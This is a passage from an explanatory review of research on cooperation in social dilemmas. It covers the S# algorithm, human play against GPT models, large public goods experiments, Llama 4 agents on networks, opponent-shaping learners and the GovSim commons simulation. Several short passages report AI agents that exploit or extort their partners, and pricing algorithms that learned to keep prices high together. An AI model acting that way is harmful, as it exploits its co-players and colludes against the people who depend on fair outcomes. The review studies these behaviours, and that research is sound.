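### How far the result supports the headline

In these three games, two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people. The paper's main claim is that S#'s cooperation with people and other programs can "rival human cooperation" in several kinds of two-player games, which is more modest than the *Science* headline that computers cooperate "better than humans". When a person played S#, the pair did about as well as two people.

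Self-play also gave S# an advantage, because two copies compute the same possible compromises, interpret each message the same way and follow the same rule about keeping agreements. The people in the study had none of these guarantees. Pairings of different algorithms are a better guide to what would happen if users ran different programs. In those pairings, S++ earned high payoffs partly by getting weaker learners to accept less, which can benefit one user without benefiting both.

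S# also had help that an agent outside the laboratory might not have. It had access to both players' payoffs and every move, so it could calculate fair compromises and detect any departure from them. The designers had also linked each message to a type of strategy or event in advance, although Snow wrote that the computers had to learn what the messages meant.

Averaging over three games also combines two skills, resisting temptation and working out whose turn it is. The Block Game, which Crandall and colleagues used in another study, illustrates the second. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks, and each tries to collect a valuable set of three. They can settle for 18 points each, but if they alternate across rounds, with one getting 40 and the other 10, each averages 25. To do this, they have to agree on a pattern and trust each other to keep to it. Sending messages substantially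 raised the payoffs that an early version of S# earned with people, even though it ignored its partner's messages.

Other learning algorithms do not match S#'s record. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a comparison in which Q-learning algorithms cooperated less than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when cooperation was risky. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error.

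### People paired with language models

Commenting on the S# work in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, Oren Etzioni, then director of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that cooperating in complex situations would take software with a good command of language. Large language models now have that command, and two 2026 studies tested whether people cooperate with them.

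In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each student had a new partner every round, so nobody could punish a defector later. Before choosing, both players sent two messages in their own words. Some students played other people, and the rest played agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with one of three instructions. Selfish agents were told to maximise their own payoff, cooperative agents to help their partner, and fair agents to balance their own interest with the common one while slightly favouring their own. None of the instructions specified which move to make.

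Students who knew they were playing a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents and with cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents almost always cooperated. In a survey afterwards, students who had played cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the cooperation or exploit it. An agent that always cooperates may therefore get less cooperation from people than one that sometimes refuses.

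Students agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with people but also broke those agreements more often, and these opposite effects explain the result for fair agents. The agents occasionally broke agreements too. Across all three types, students cooperated most when agents broke a few promises and less when agents broke many. The three types also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated, and Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, so the broken promises may not have caused the difference in cooperation.

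In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people in Britain played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round each time. By the same kind of calculation as in the previous section, the threat of permanent defection could sustain cooperation whenever that chance was above 35%. Most participants played GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and knew that it was an AI.

| Partner | Chance to chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
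| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before the first round | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69.0% |

A single conversation produced almost the whole effect. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, with or without a chat, so the improvement in that round came from the people.

With a chat before every round, pairs that included GPT-5.2 cooperated 14 percentage points more often than pairs of people. People paired with the model cooperated only about 8 points more often than people paired with each other, and by the last three games that difference was no longer statistically clear. The rest of the 14-point gap arose because the model rarely defected. The comparison is also imperfect because people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but 40 seconds with each other, and the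 two groups played at different universities.

Tit for tat was the most common strategy among people who chatted with a human partner before every round, used by an estimated 40% of participants. When people played GPT-5.2 under the same conditions, tit for tat disappeared from the estimates, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. Tit for tat best fitted the model's own play in every version of the experiment, though the model punished a defection for longer than people did.

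The study didn't pair GPT-5.2 agents with each other, so it can't show whether two of them would match two copies of S#. It cites an earlier experiment in which two agents running on GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates. How often they cooperated hardly changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating, although both affect whether cooperation is worthwhile.

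## People in large groups, and language models in their places

The experiments with S# and GPT-5.2 show how often people cooperate in pairs. Economists have been measuring cooperation in much larger groups since the early 1990s, and they had reason to expect little of it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of providing what all their members want, because each contribution is too small for the others to notice.

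### Public goods games with 4 to 1,000 people

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups did worse when the private return (what a contributor gets back from each unit paid in) fell as the group grew, but not when it stayed the same.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, every student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. Each round lasted several days. Paying so many people in cash would have cost too much, so most of the 1,908 students earned up to three points on their final course grade.

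Groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten when the private return was 0.30, but group size made no clear difference when it was 0.75. In three further experiments, groups of 40 played for cash in a single sitting and contributed even more, so the unusual rewards do not explain the result.

The figures for the groups of 100 may understate people's willingness to contribute. The software counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing, and from the sixth round on, more than a third of the members missed each round. In two of these groups, 37% and 39% of members contributed nothing in the last round, and most of them had probably not logged in.

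However, the constant private return gave the large groups an advantage. With a private return of 0.30, the multiplier *k* is 1.2 for four players and 30 for 100. If everyone contributed everything, each member would gain 10 cents per round in the group of four and $14.50 in the group of 100, compared with nobody contributing. Isaac and colleagues also tried a private return of 0.03 in groups of 40, which makes *k* 1.2 again. Contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds, and the groups did about as badly as small groups at 0.30.

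In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested Olson's claim with private returns of only 2 or 4 cents for each euro contributed. The researchers needed more seats than one laboratory had, so they linked laboratories at four German universities over the internet. Each participant received €1.20 in each of ten rounds, and eight groups played each version of the game. The table shows the average share of that money that participants contributed, where *k* is the private return multiplied by the group size.

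| Group size | Private return | *k* | First round | Last round | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

At the same private return, groups of 100 contributed two or three percentage points more than groups of 60. Raising the private return from 0.02 to 0.04 added about nine points in both group sizes. Contributions in groups of 100 with a private return of 0.04 did not differ significantly from those in groups of eight with a private return of 0.25, although eight groups of each kind are too few to detect a small difference.

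Large groups did less well in the two versions with *k* = 2. Full cooperation would double everyone's money in both, but groups of eight contributed 26.9% and groups of 100 only 13.4%. A contributor in the larger group got back 2 cents per euro instead of 25, so the weaker incentive, the larger group size or both could explain the lower contributions.

Weimann and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more when the benefit of everyone cooperating is easier to see. Their rough measure of how easy it is to see is the private return minus 1 / *n*. This equals (*k* − 1) / *n*, the group's net gain from one contributed unit divided by the number of members. With the same *k*, it is 0.125 for the groups of eight and 0.01 for the groups of 100. They then ran eight more versions, with groups of 20 to 60, and report that the results supported their idea.

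The largest experiment is harder to fit into this explanation. In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) recruited 100 people for one public goods game and 1,004 for another. In the smaller game 92 people made a first decision, and in the larger one 933 did. Each day for 14 days, each person received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The private return was 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger one, so *k* was about 10 in both.

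People first contributed a little under half of their points. Average contributions rose for two or three days and then declined slowly, and the researchers could not distinguish the two groups' results. By Weimann and colleagues' measure, the benefit of cooperating was about ten times harder to see in the larger group, which should have lowered contributions. However, Pereda and colleagues ran only one game of each size and name the small number of repetitions as their main limitation. People also dropped out over the two weeks, but those who left had contributed about as much as those who stayed.

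### Whether size itself lowered cooperation

When researchers kept the private return constant, larger groups contributed as much as smaller ones or slightly more. When they let it fall as groups grew, the results were mixed. Isaac and Walker found less cooperation in larger groups, as did Weimann and colleagues when they compared groups of eight and 100 with the same multiplier. Pereda and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between groups of 100 and 1,000. None of these results suggests that adding members makes people less cooperative when the incentives stay the same.

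Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, cite an analysis of 27 earlier experiments that found group size had a mild positive effect on cooperation. In their own study, the same people played in groups of 5 to 40 and cooperated slightly more in the larger groups. About half never cooperated at any size. Every participant started in the group of 40 and moved to smaller groups over the following months, so a gradual loss of interest in cooperating could have produced the same pattern.

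The effect also depends on the game. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports that groups of 40 contributed more than groups of four in a public goods game with a private return of 0.5. But in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, fewer people cooperated as the group grew. People may be responding to how much each of them would gain if everyone cooperated, an explanation that Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez discuss. This gain grows with the group in a public goods game with a fixed private return, but not in every social dilemma.

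Contributions fell over time at every group size. In Weimann and colleagues' experiment, people knew that the tenth round was the last, and purely selfish players would have contributed nothing from the start. People contributed between a quarter and two-fifths of their money in the first round, but between 3% and 13% in the last. Weimann and colleagues cite a theory by Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter that explains the decline by conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as enough others do. In this theory, conditional cooperators reduce their contributions as they learn that others contribute less than they do.

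The number of rounds still to come also seems to matter. Isaac and colleagues ran games of 40 or 60 rounds with experienced groups of ten. In the 40-round games, average contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. In the single 60-round game, they fell from 51% to 19.2%, and at any given round they had fallen less than in the shorter games. Learning from earlier rounds alone would not explain why the length of the game made a difference.

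What people learn about each other can change their behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. In most of Pereda and colleagues' games, participants saw the group's average contribution. In two groups of about 100, they instead saw how many people had contributed each amount. By the sixth day, most of these participants were contributing either everything or nothing. Their average contribution was similar to the other groups', although it kept rising for eight days instead of three. An AI agent that sees every player's contribution is therefore playing under different conditions from a person who sees only the average.

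### The experiment with 1,229 people

An experiment can also involve many people but keep each game small by having each person play only with a few neighbours in a network. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did this with 1,229 people and published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2012.

They placed 625 people on a lattice, a 25-by-25 grid in which everyone had four neighbours. The grid had no edges, because people on one side were neighbours of those on the opposite side. The other 604 people formed an uneven network, in which each person had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

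In each round, participants chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. When two cooperators met, each earned 7 points. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors also earned nothing. A person with four cooperating neighbours earned 28 points by cooperating and 40 by defecting. Participants saw their neighbours' previous choices and earnings, but did not know how many rounds they would play.

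Theorists expected the shape of the network to affect cooperation. In a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, players copy successful neighbours, and cooperators on a lattice can survive by forming clusters in which they mostly meet each other. Later models predicted that cooperation would be higher still on uneven networks.

People did not behave as these models predicted. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data, reports that about 60% cooperated at first on both networks, and that cooperation then levelled off at about 35%. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) examines another lattice experiment, in which 400 people played in 25 separate groups, and also describes human cooperation as substantially lower than theory predicted.

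*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation, using a model that replaces copying with the behaviour researchers had observed in people. Some players mostly cooperate, some mostly defect, and others are "moody" conditional cooperators, whose response to their neighbours depends on whether they themselves cooperated in the previous round. With this mixture, the model produces the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a population that mixes freely.

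### Language models on the same networks

In 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, including Gracia-Lázaro, replaced the participants with language models. They first tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the lattice. In each test, one model filled all 625 places.

The models cooperated at very different rates. Alibaba's Qwen3 cooperated the most. Other developers had altered the alignment training of two Llama models, and these behaved differently from the originals. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its results came closest to people's, so its resemblance to people is partly a result of that choice. If they had chosen Qwen3, they would have reported much more cooperation on the same network with the same payoffs.

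The researchers kept the prompt close to the instructions for human participants. They called the two choices green and brown so that a model would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma, and told each agent to maximise its own earnings. They also told the agents that their neighbours were humans, which they say substantially affected the results. The study therefore does not show how the same models would play if told their neighbours were AI agents.

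In a control condition, each player's neighbours changed after every round, but the number of neighbours stayed the same. The table shows the average cooperation rate in each of the four conditions. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, which is larger when some players cooperate much more than others.

| Network | Neighbours | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
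| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice | Fixed | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven | Fixed | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice | Reshuffled | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven | Reshuffled | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents also fell early and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels on the two fixed networks. The agents cooperated less than people in three conditions and slightly more in the fourth. Reshuffling neighbours reduced cooperation among people on both networks, but among the agents only on the lattice.

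The difference in total payoff on the fixed lattice was probably moderate too. Two cooperators earn 14 points between them, and a cooperator and a defector still earn 10. If cooperators were scattered at random, people's average cooperation rate would give a welfare efficiency of about 0.47, and Llama 4's would give about 0.38.

These figures do not show that people cooperate better than language models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in simulations, and they state that they were not asking which plays better. A model that cooperated in every round would have failed as a stand-in.

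### How the individual players differed

On the fixed lattice, the Llama 4 agents hardly differed in how cooperative they were, while some people were clearly more cooperative than others throughout the game. If every agent had the same 29% chance of cooperating in every round, luck alone would give their cooperation rates a spread of 0.05 to 0.06 over 50 to 70 rounds, close to the 0.069 that the researchers measured. The same calculation for people gives 0.06 to 0.07, but their actual spread was 0.170.

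Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a related comparison between people and simulated players who all cooperated at random at people's average rate. They concluded that chance could largely explain the differences between people on the fixed lattice. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a spread among people more than twice as large as chance would produce.

On the fixed uneven network, Llama 4 agents varied almost as much as people did. The network may explain this, because an agent with 16 neighbours faces a different situation from one with two, whereas all agents on the lattice are in the same position. On the lattice, Qwen3 agents, like Llama 4 agents, varied less than people did. Llama 4's low variety there persisted when the researchers changed how much randomness the agents used in choosing their words.

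The original experiment suggested that some participants had no stable strategy or even chose at random. To imitate them, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the Llama 4 agents with players who cooperated or defected with equal probability. These players cooperate more often than the average Llama 4 agent, so adding them almost automatically widens the spread in how often players cooperate.

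The mixed population resembled people more closely in some ways. On the fixed uneven network, the correlation between its round-to-round changes in cooperation and people's rose from 0.15 to 0.34. Its distribution of individual cooperation rates moved closer to that of people on the reshuffled lattice, but slightly further from it on the fixed uneven network.

Random players could not make the remaining agents respond to their neighbours as people did. Among people, the chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. This relationship differed between people who had just cooperated and those who had just defected.

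Llama 4 often reacted more strongly to its neighbours than people did, and its responses did not consistently follow a straight line. After a defection on the fixed lattice, cooperating neighbours had the opposite effect on agents to the one they had on people. After an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points, and by 25 points when 20% of the population played randomly. Results were consistent across twenty repetitions of the simulation, so an unusual run is unlikely to be the cause.

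Two populations can therefore have similar cooperation rates even though their members follow different rules. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that matching people's average cooperation rate may be enough for a model to forecast overall cooperation under conditions close to the original experiment. To predict how people would respond to new incentives or different neighbours, a model would also have to reproduce how individuals choose.

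## Agents that learn to cooperate by playing each other

The people and language models in the previous section brought habits of cooperating or defecting into the game. A reinforcement learner starts with no such habits and has to discover from its own rewards that cooperation is worthwhile. Researchers have built learners that do this in two-player games, but they have run few tests with more players, and none with more than seven.

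### Why independent learners end up defecting

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Any method that works for one agent can then train many. But the other agents are learning too, so the surroundings keep changing, and an independent learner ignores how its own behaviour causes some of those changes.

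*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested such learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. For a patient player, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in return by more than 50 percentage points.

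An untrained partner moves more or less at random, so cooperating with it doesn't lead it to cooperate in return, and each learner shifts towards defection. Once both defect all the time, neither experiences reciprocity, so neither can learn that it would have given a higher payoff. Pairs of independent learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for constant defection.

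Independent learning can also lead to cooperation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which Q-learning agents that began with optimistic estimates learned a cooperative strategy in self-play. Some pricing algorithms have also learned to keep prices high together.

In most real dilemmas, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built two games that work this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

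The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps, varying how long apples and removed players took to return. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. They fired much more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. To check whether the game was a social dilemma, the researchers matched agents that had learned to be peaceful with agents that had learned to be aggressive. In most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

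More patient agents were more aggressive, although patience supports cooperation in the theory of repeated games. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker benefits from removing a rival only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking up apples.

Network size had the opposite effect in the other game, Wolfpack, where two wolves could earn more by catching their prey together. Hunting together was the harder skill to learn, and larger networks did it more often. More capable learners are therefore not always more cooperative. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, suggest using such agents as stand-ins for the rational, self-interested people of economic theory. However, the effect of network size means that the agents'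 behaviour depends on what they can learn as well as on their incentives.

### Learning to influence what a partner learns

In opponent shaping, a learner takes account of how its own behaviour changes what the other player learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method, called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. In its simplest form, with one number per player, LOLA changes player 1's strategy by

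δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂,

where δ and η set how far player 1 and its partner move in each learning step. An independent learner uses only the part before the plus sign, which shifts its strategy in whatever direction currently raises its own reward. The rest of the formula multiplies two effects. One is how much player 1 would gain if its partner's strategy changed. The other is how much player 1's strategy alters the direction in which the partner's own reward pushes it.

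Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability *r* if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Over a long game, player 1 cooperates in a share *rq* of the rounds, so the average payoffs are

V₁ = −2 − *rq* + 2*q* and V₂ = −2 − *q* + 2*rq*.

In this example, *r* and *q* both start at 0.5, with δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. Returning cooperation more often lowers player 1's score in the short run, since ∂V₁/∂*r* = −*q* = −0.5. An independent learner therefore lowers *r* by 0.05, to 0.45. For LOLA, ∂V₁/∂*q* = 2 − *r* = 1.5 and ∂²V₂/∂*r*∂*q* = 2, so the shaping term adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.15. Combined with the same 0.05 decrease, this raises *r* by 0.10, to 0.60.

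Player 2's reward changes with *q* at the rate 2*r* − 1, which is −0.1 after the independent learner's step and +0.2 after LOLA's. Player 2 will therefore learn to cooperate less with the independent learner and more with LOLA. The effect depends on repeated play. In a single round with these payoffs, the shaping term is zero because a player gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does.

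Foerster and colleagues trained each combination of learners in the repeated game. The table shows the average payoff per round when the learners could calculate their expected rewards exactly.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learner and independent learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

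Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned to play tit for tat. A player earned more by using LOLA than by learning independently, whichever method its partner used, so even a selfish user would have a reason to adopt it. An independent learner also did better with a LOLA partner than with another independent learner, although the LOLA agent got the larger share of the gain.

This version of LOLA needs access to the numbers inside its partner's strategy, which a competitor would be unlikely to share. The researchers tested LOLA with and without this access in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins, and each agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. With access, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. When they had to estimate their partner's strategy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%. Independent learners took coins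 without regard to colour.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same problem and modifies the method to make it more stable.

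### A simpler rule for opponent shaping

Advantage Alignment, the method Duque and colleagues developed, does not need to simulate the partner's next learning step. It assumes only that the partner learns to increase its own reward and favours actions from which it expects more. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. An ordinary learner takes an action more often if its own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that figure with

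adjusted advantage = own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage now,

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ, a number up to 1, gives less weight to rewards that are further away in time.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the game has gone well for the agent and its past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so the agent learns to cooperate more in that situation. If the game has gone badly and the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, so the agent learns to cooperate less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting strategy closely resembled tit for tat.

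Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's shaping term can be written in a similar form. They also proved that their extra term is zero whenever the players are at an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the extra term can't help two players who have already settled on it. The method also needs an estimate of the partner's advantage, which their algorithm learns from the partner's rewards. Companies with competing agents might not share that information.

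Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that independent training pushed models towards greedy play in every game tested, and uses Advantage Alignment to look for cooperative strategies that are not easily exploited. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), models trained to shape others exploited their co-players in all three games tested, whatever strategy the co-player started with. An agent that can shape its partner may exploit it if the partner cannot do the same in return.

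### Learning from varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found a way for agents to learn this mutual influence without a special shaping rule. They trained agents to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

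An agent in this position does best by working out from the first moves how its opponent behaves and then adapting. It does this using the history of the game, much as a language model uses its prompt, while the numbers in its neural network stay fixed until the game ends. This fast adjustment is called in-context learning.

An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion: its partner can make cooperation worthwhile for it while keeping most of the benefit. In this experiment, as before, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2, so each agent gained 1 point from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Suppose an extorter returns cooperation with a probability of 0.6 and always answers defection with defection. A partner that always cooperates then averages 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 points per round, which is better than the 0 from mutual defection. The extorter averages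 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

If both agents use this strategy, each gives up 1 point by cooperating and gets back an average of 1.2 in the next round, so each learns to return cooperation more often. This increases the other's gain from cooperating, and both probabilities can rise until each agent earns 1 point per round.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against the simple strategies and confirmed that it adapted to its opponent within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Finally, they let two extorters train against each other, and both became more cooperative.

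The researchers ran the experiment with two learning methods. Their own method trains a network to predict how the game will continue and uses the predictions to choose moves. The other is a standard method called A2C. In the extortion stage, the extorter earned about 0.9 points per round with the researchers' method and about 1.25 with A2C. Only the A2C extorter earned more than the 1 point it would have got from mutual cooperation. When two A2C extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection.

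Agents using either method learned to cooperate with each other when they trained against the full mixture of opponents. The researchers then removed parts of the training to see which were necessary. Agents learned to defect if they trained only against other learners, or if they received a description of their opponent at the start of each game. An agent that knows it is facing another learner does not have to work out its opponent's strategy, so it can learn to defect against learners while still adapting to the simple strategies.

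The results suggest that developers could encourage cooperation by training agents against varied opponents without telling the agents who they are facing. Weis and colleagues call this a scalable path to cooperation, but they tested only two-player games, and their agents ran on small neural networks, not large language models.

### What changes with more players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested opponent shaping in four games with three to five players. They used LOLA and Shaper, a method in which an agent plays 1,000 games of 100 rounds while the other players learn, and only then updates its own strategy. A single Shaper agent often improved the group's total payoff compared with a group of independent learners, but the improvement shrank with more players.

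In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total payoff was highest when about a third of the players used Shaper. When a majority used it, the total fell because the Shaper agents exploited the remaining independent learners too heavily. In two games where cooperation works only if enough players take part, adding Shaper agents did not raise the total.

One likely reason for the decline is that an agent with several co-players still makes only one move per round, so it cannot reward one of them without rewarding the others. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2. Suppose the shaping agent cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its co-players who cooperated in the previous round. A co-player that cooperates then gets back, on average, 2 points divided by the number of co-players, which is 2 points in a two-player game, 0.5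 in a five-player game and 0.002 in a game with 1,000 players, far less than the 1 point it lost. If the shaping agent instead cooperated only when all its co-players had cooperated in the previous round, a single mistake would end cooperation, as the second section showed.

Advantage Alignment had a more encouraging result with seven players. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and not at all once a patch is empty. Five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two agents that over-harvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish reference agent scores 1, the five copies averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. The five copies also kept more patches alive for longer.

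However, this score counts only what the five copies harvested, so it does not measure the whole group's welfare. The researchers also picked the best of ten trained agents and had it play alongside copies of itself. They did not compare the results with people's.

Calculation also grows with the number of players. LOLA computes how an agent's strategy affects the learning of each co-player, using second derivatives that link the two strategies. In a game with 1,000 learners, each would need 999 of these terms for every update, or 999,000 across the group. Simulations in which users copy successful ready-made strategies don't need these calculations because the agents themselves do not learn.

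Advantage Alignment takes less computation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula for any number of players, which adds one product for each co-player. The agent's own past advantages are the same in every product, so the agent can add up the co-players' current advantages and multiply once. But it still needs an estimate of every co-player's advantage. If the errors in these estimates are independent and equally large, the error in the sum for 999 co-players is about 32 times the error for one. This would make it harder to detect the effect of a single action.

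### Environments with thousands of learning agents

Researchers have trained far larger groups than these, but not to test opponent shaping. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a platform that can run up to one million agents on a single server, though that figure is not the size of a cooperation experiment. This scale is possible because the agents share one neural network, and each has an identity code that lets it behave differently from the others.

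In Pursuit, one of the researchers' three example games, predators learn to surround prey with nearby teammates, which earns them a reward at every later step. In Battle, two armies of hundreds of agents learn tactics such as encirclement. Both games reward agents for working with their teammates, so they test teamwork rather than cooperation in a social dilemma.

The third game, Gathering, is the closest to a social dilemma. Agents can eat food or kill each other to keep it for themselves. They learned to rush for the food and attack any agent that came close. Sharing a neural network did not make them cooperative, because each agent still earned rewards for itself. Zheng and colleagues describe these behaviours but do not report a cooperation rate or compare the group's total payoff with the highest total possible.

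Neural MMO, a platform modelled on online role-playing games, puts large populations of agents in a shared world where they must find food and fight to survive. The paper that introduced it, *Neural MMO* (2019), mentions the emergence of cooperation as something researchers could use it to study. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021), Suarez, Du and colleagues found that agents trained in large populations explored more and learned a progression of skills. The paper left cooperation among many teams as an open question.

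A later version supports more than 1,000 agents and lets them trade. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a competition in which teams gathered resources, bartered and fought other teams to survive. Trade can benefit both sides, but the competition ranked entrants against one another, so a team could move up without making the teams better off overall.

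## Language models sharing a fund or a resource in small groups

The reinforcement learners in the previous section cooperated only if their training rewards had led them to. A language model starts the game with habits from its earlier training, so it may cooperate even when cooperating doesn't benefit it. To test whether it is cooperating out of habit, researchers can change the payoffs or the other players and see whether its choices change.

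### How often the resource survived in GovSim

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which five fishers share a lake, most models failed to cooperate even though cooperating would have left them better off. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to take, see what everyone took, and discuss it. Piatti and colleagues also built two versions with the same arithmetic, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factory owners polluting a river. They made each group from five copies of the same model and ran each version five times.

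The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made the resource last a full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models never did, and each averaged less than two months.

Greed alone does not explain these failures well, because agents that emptied the lake in the first month got only a sixth of what a year of careful fishing would have given them. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models could not work out the long-term effects of what they took. Survival improved when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reproduces that sentence, which warns that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The warning gives agents a calculation they might otherwise get wrong and prompts them to consider what would happen if everyone acted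 as they do, and either effect could explain the improvement.

Cooperation was also fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months and then added a fifth that was told to care only about its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Researchers still use GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, uses it to study self-governance. But the survival rates above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how current models would manage the lake.

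### Models trained to reason step by step

In public goods games, models that reason at length before answering mostly cooperated less than models that don't. If poor foresight destroyed the lake, one might expect them to cooperate more.

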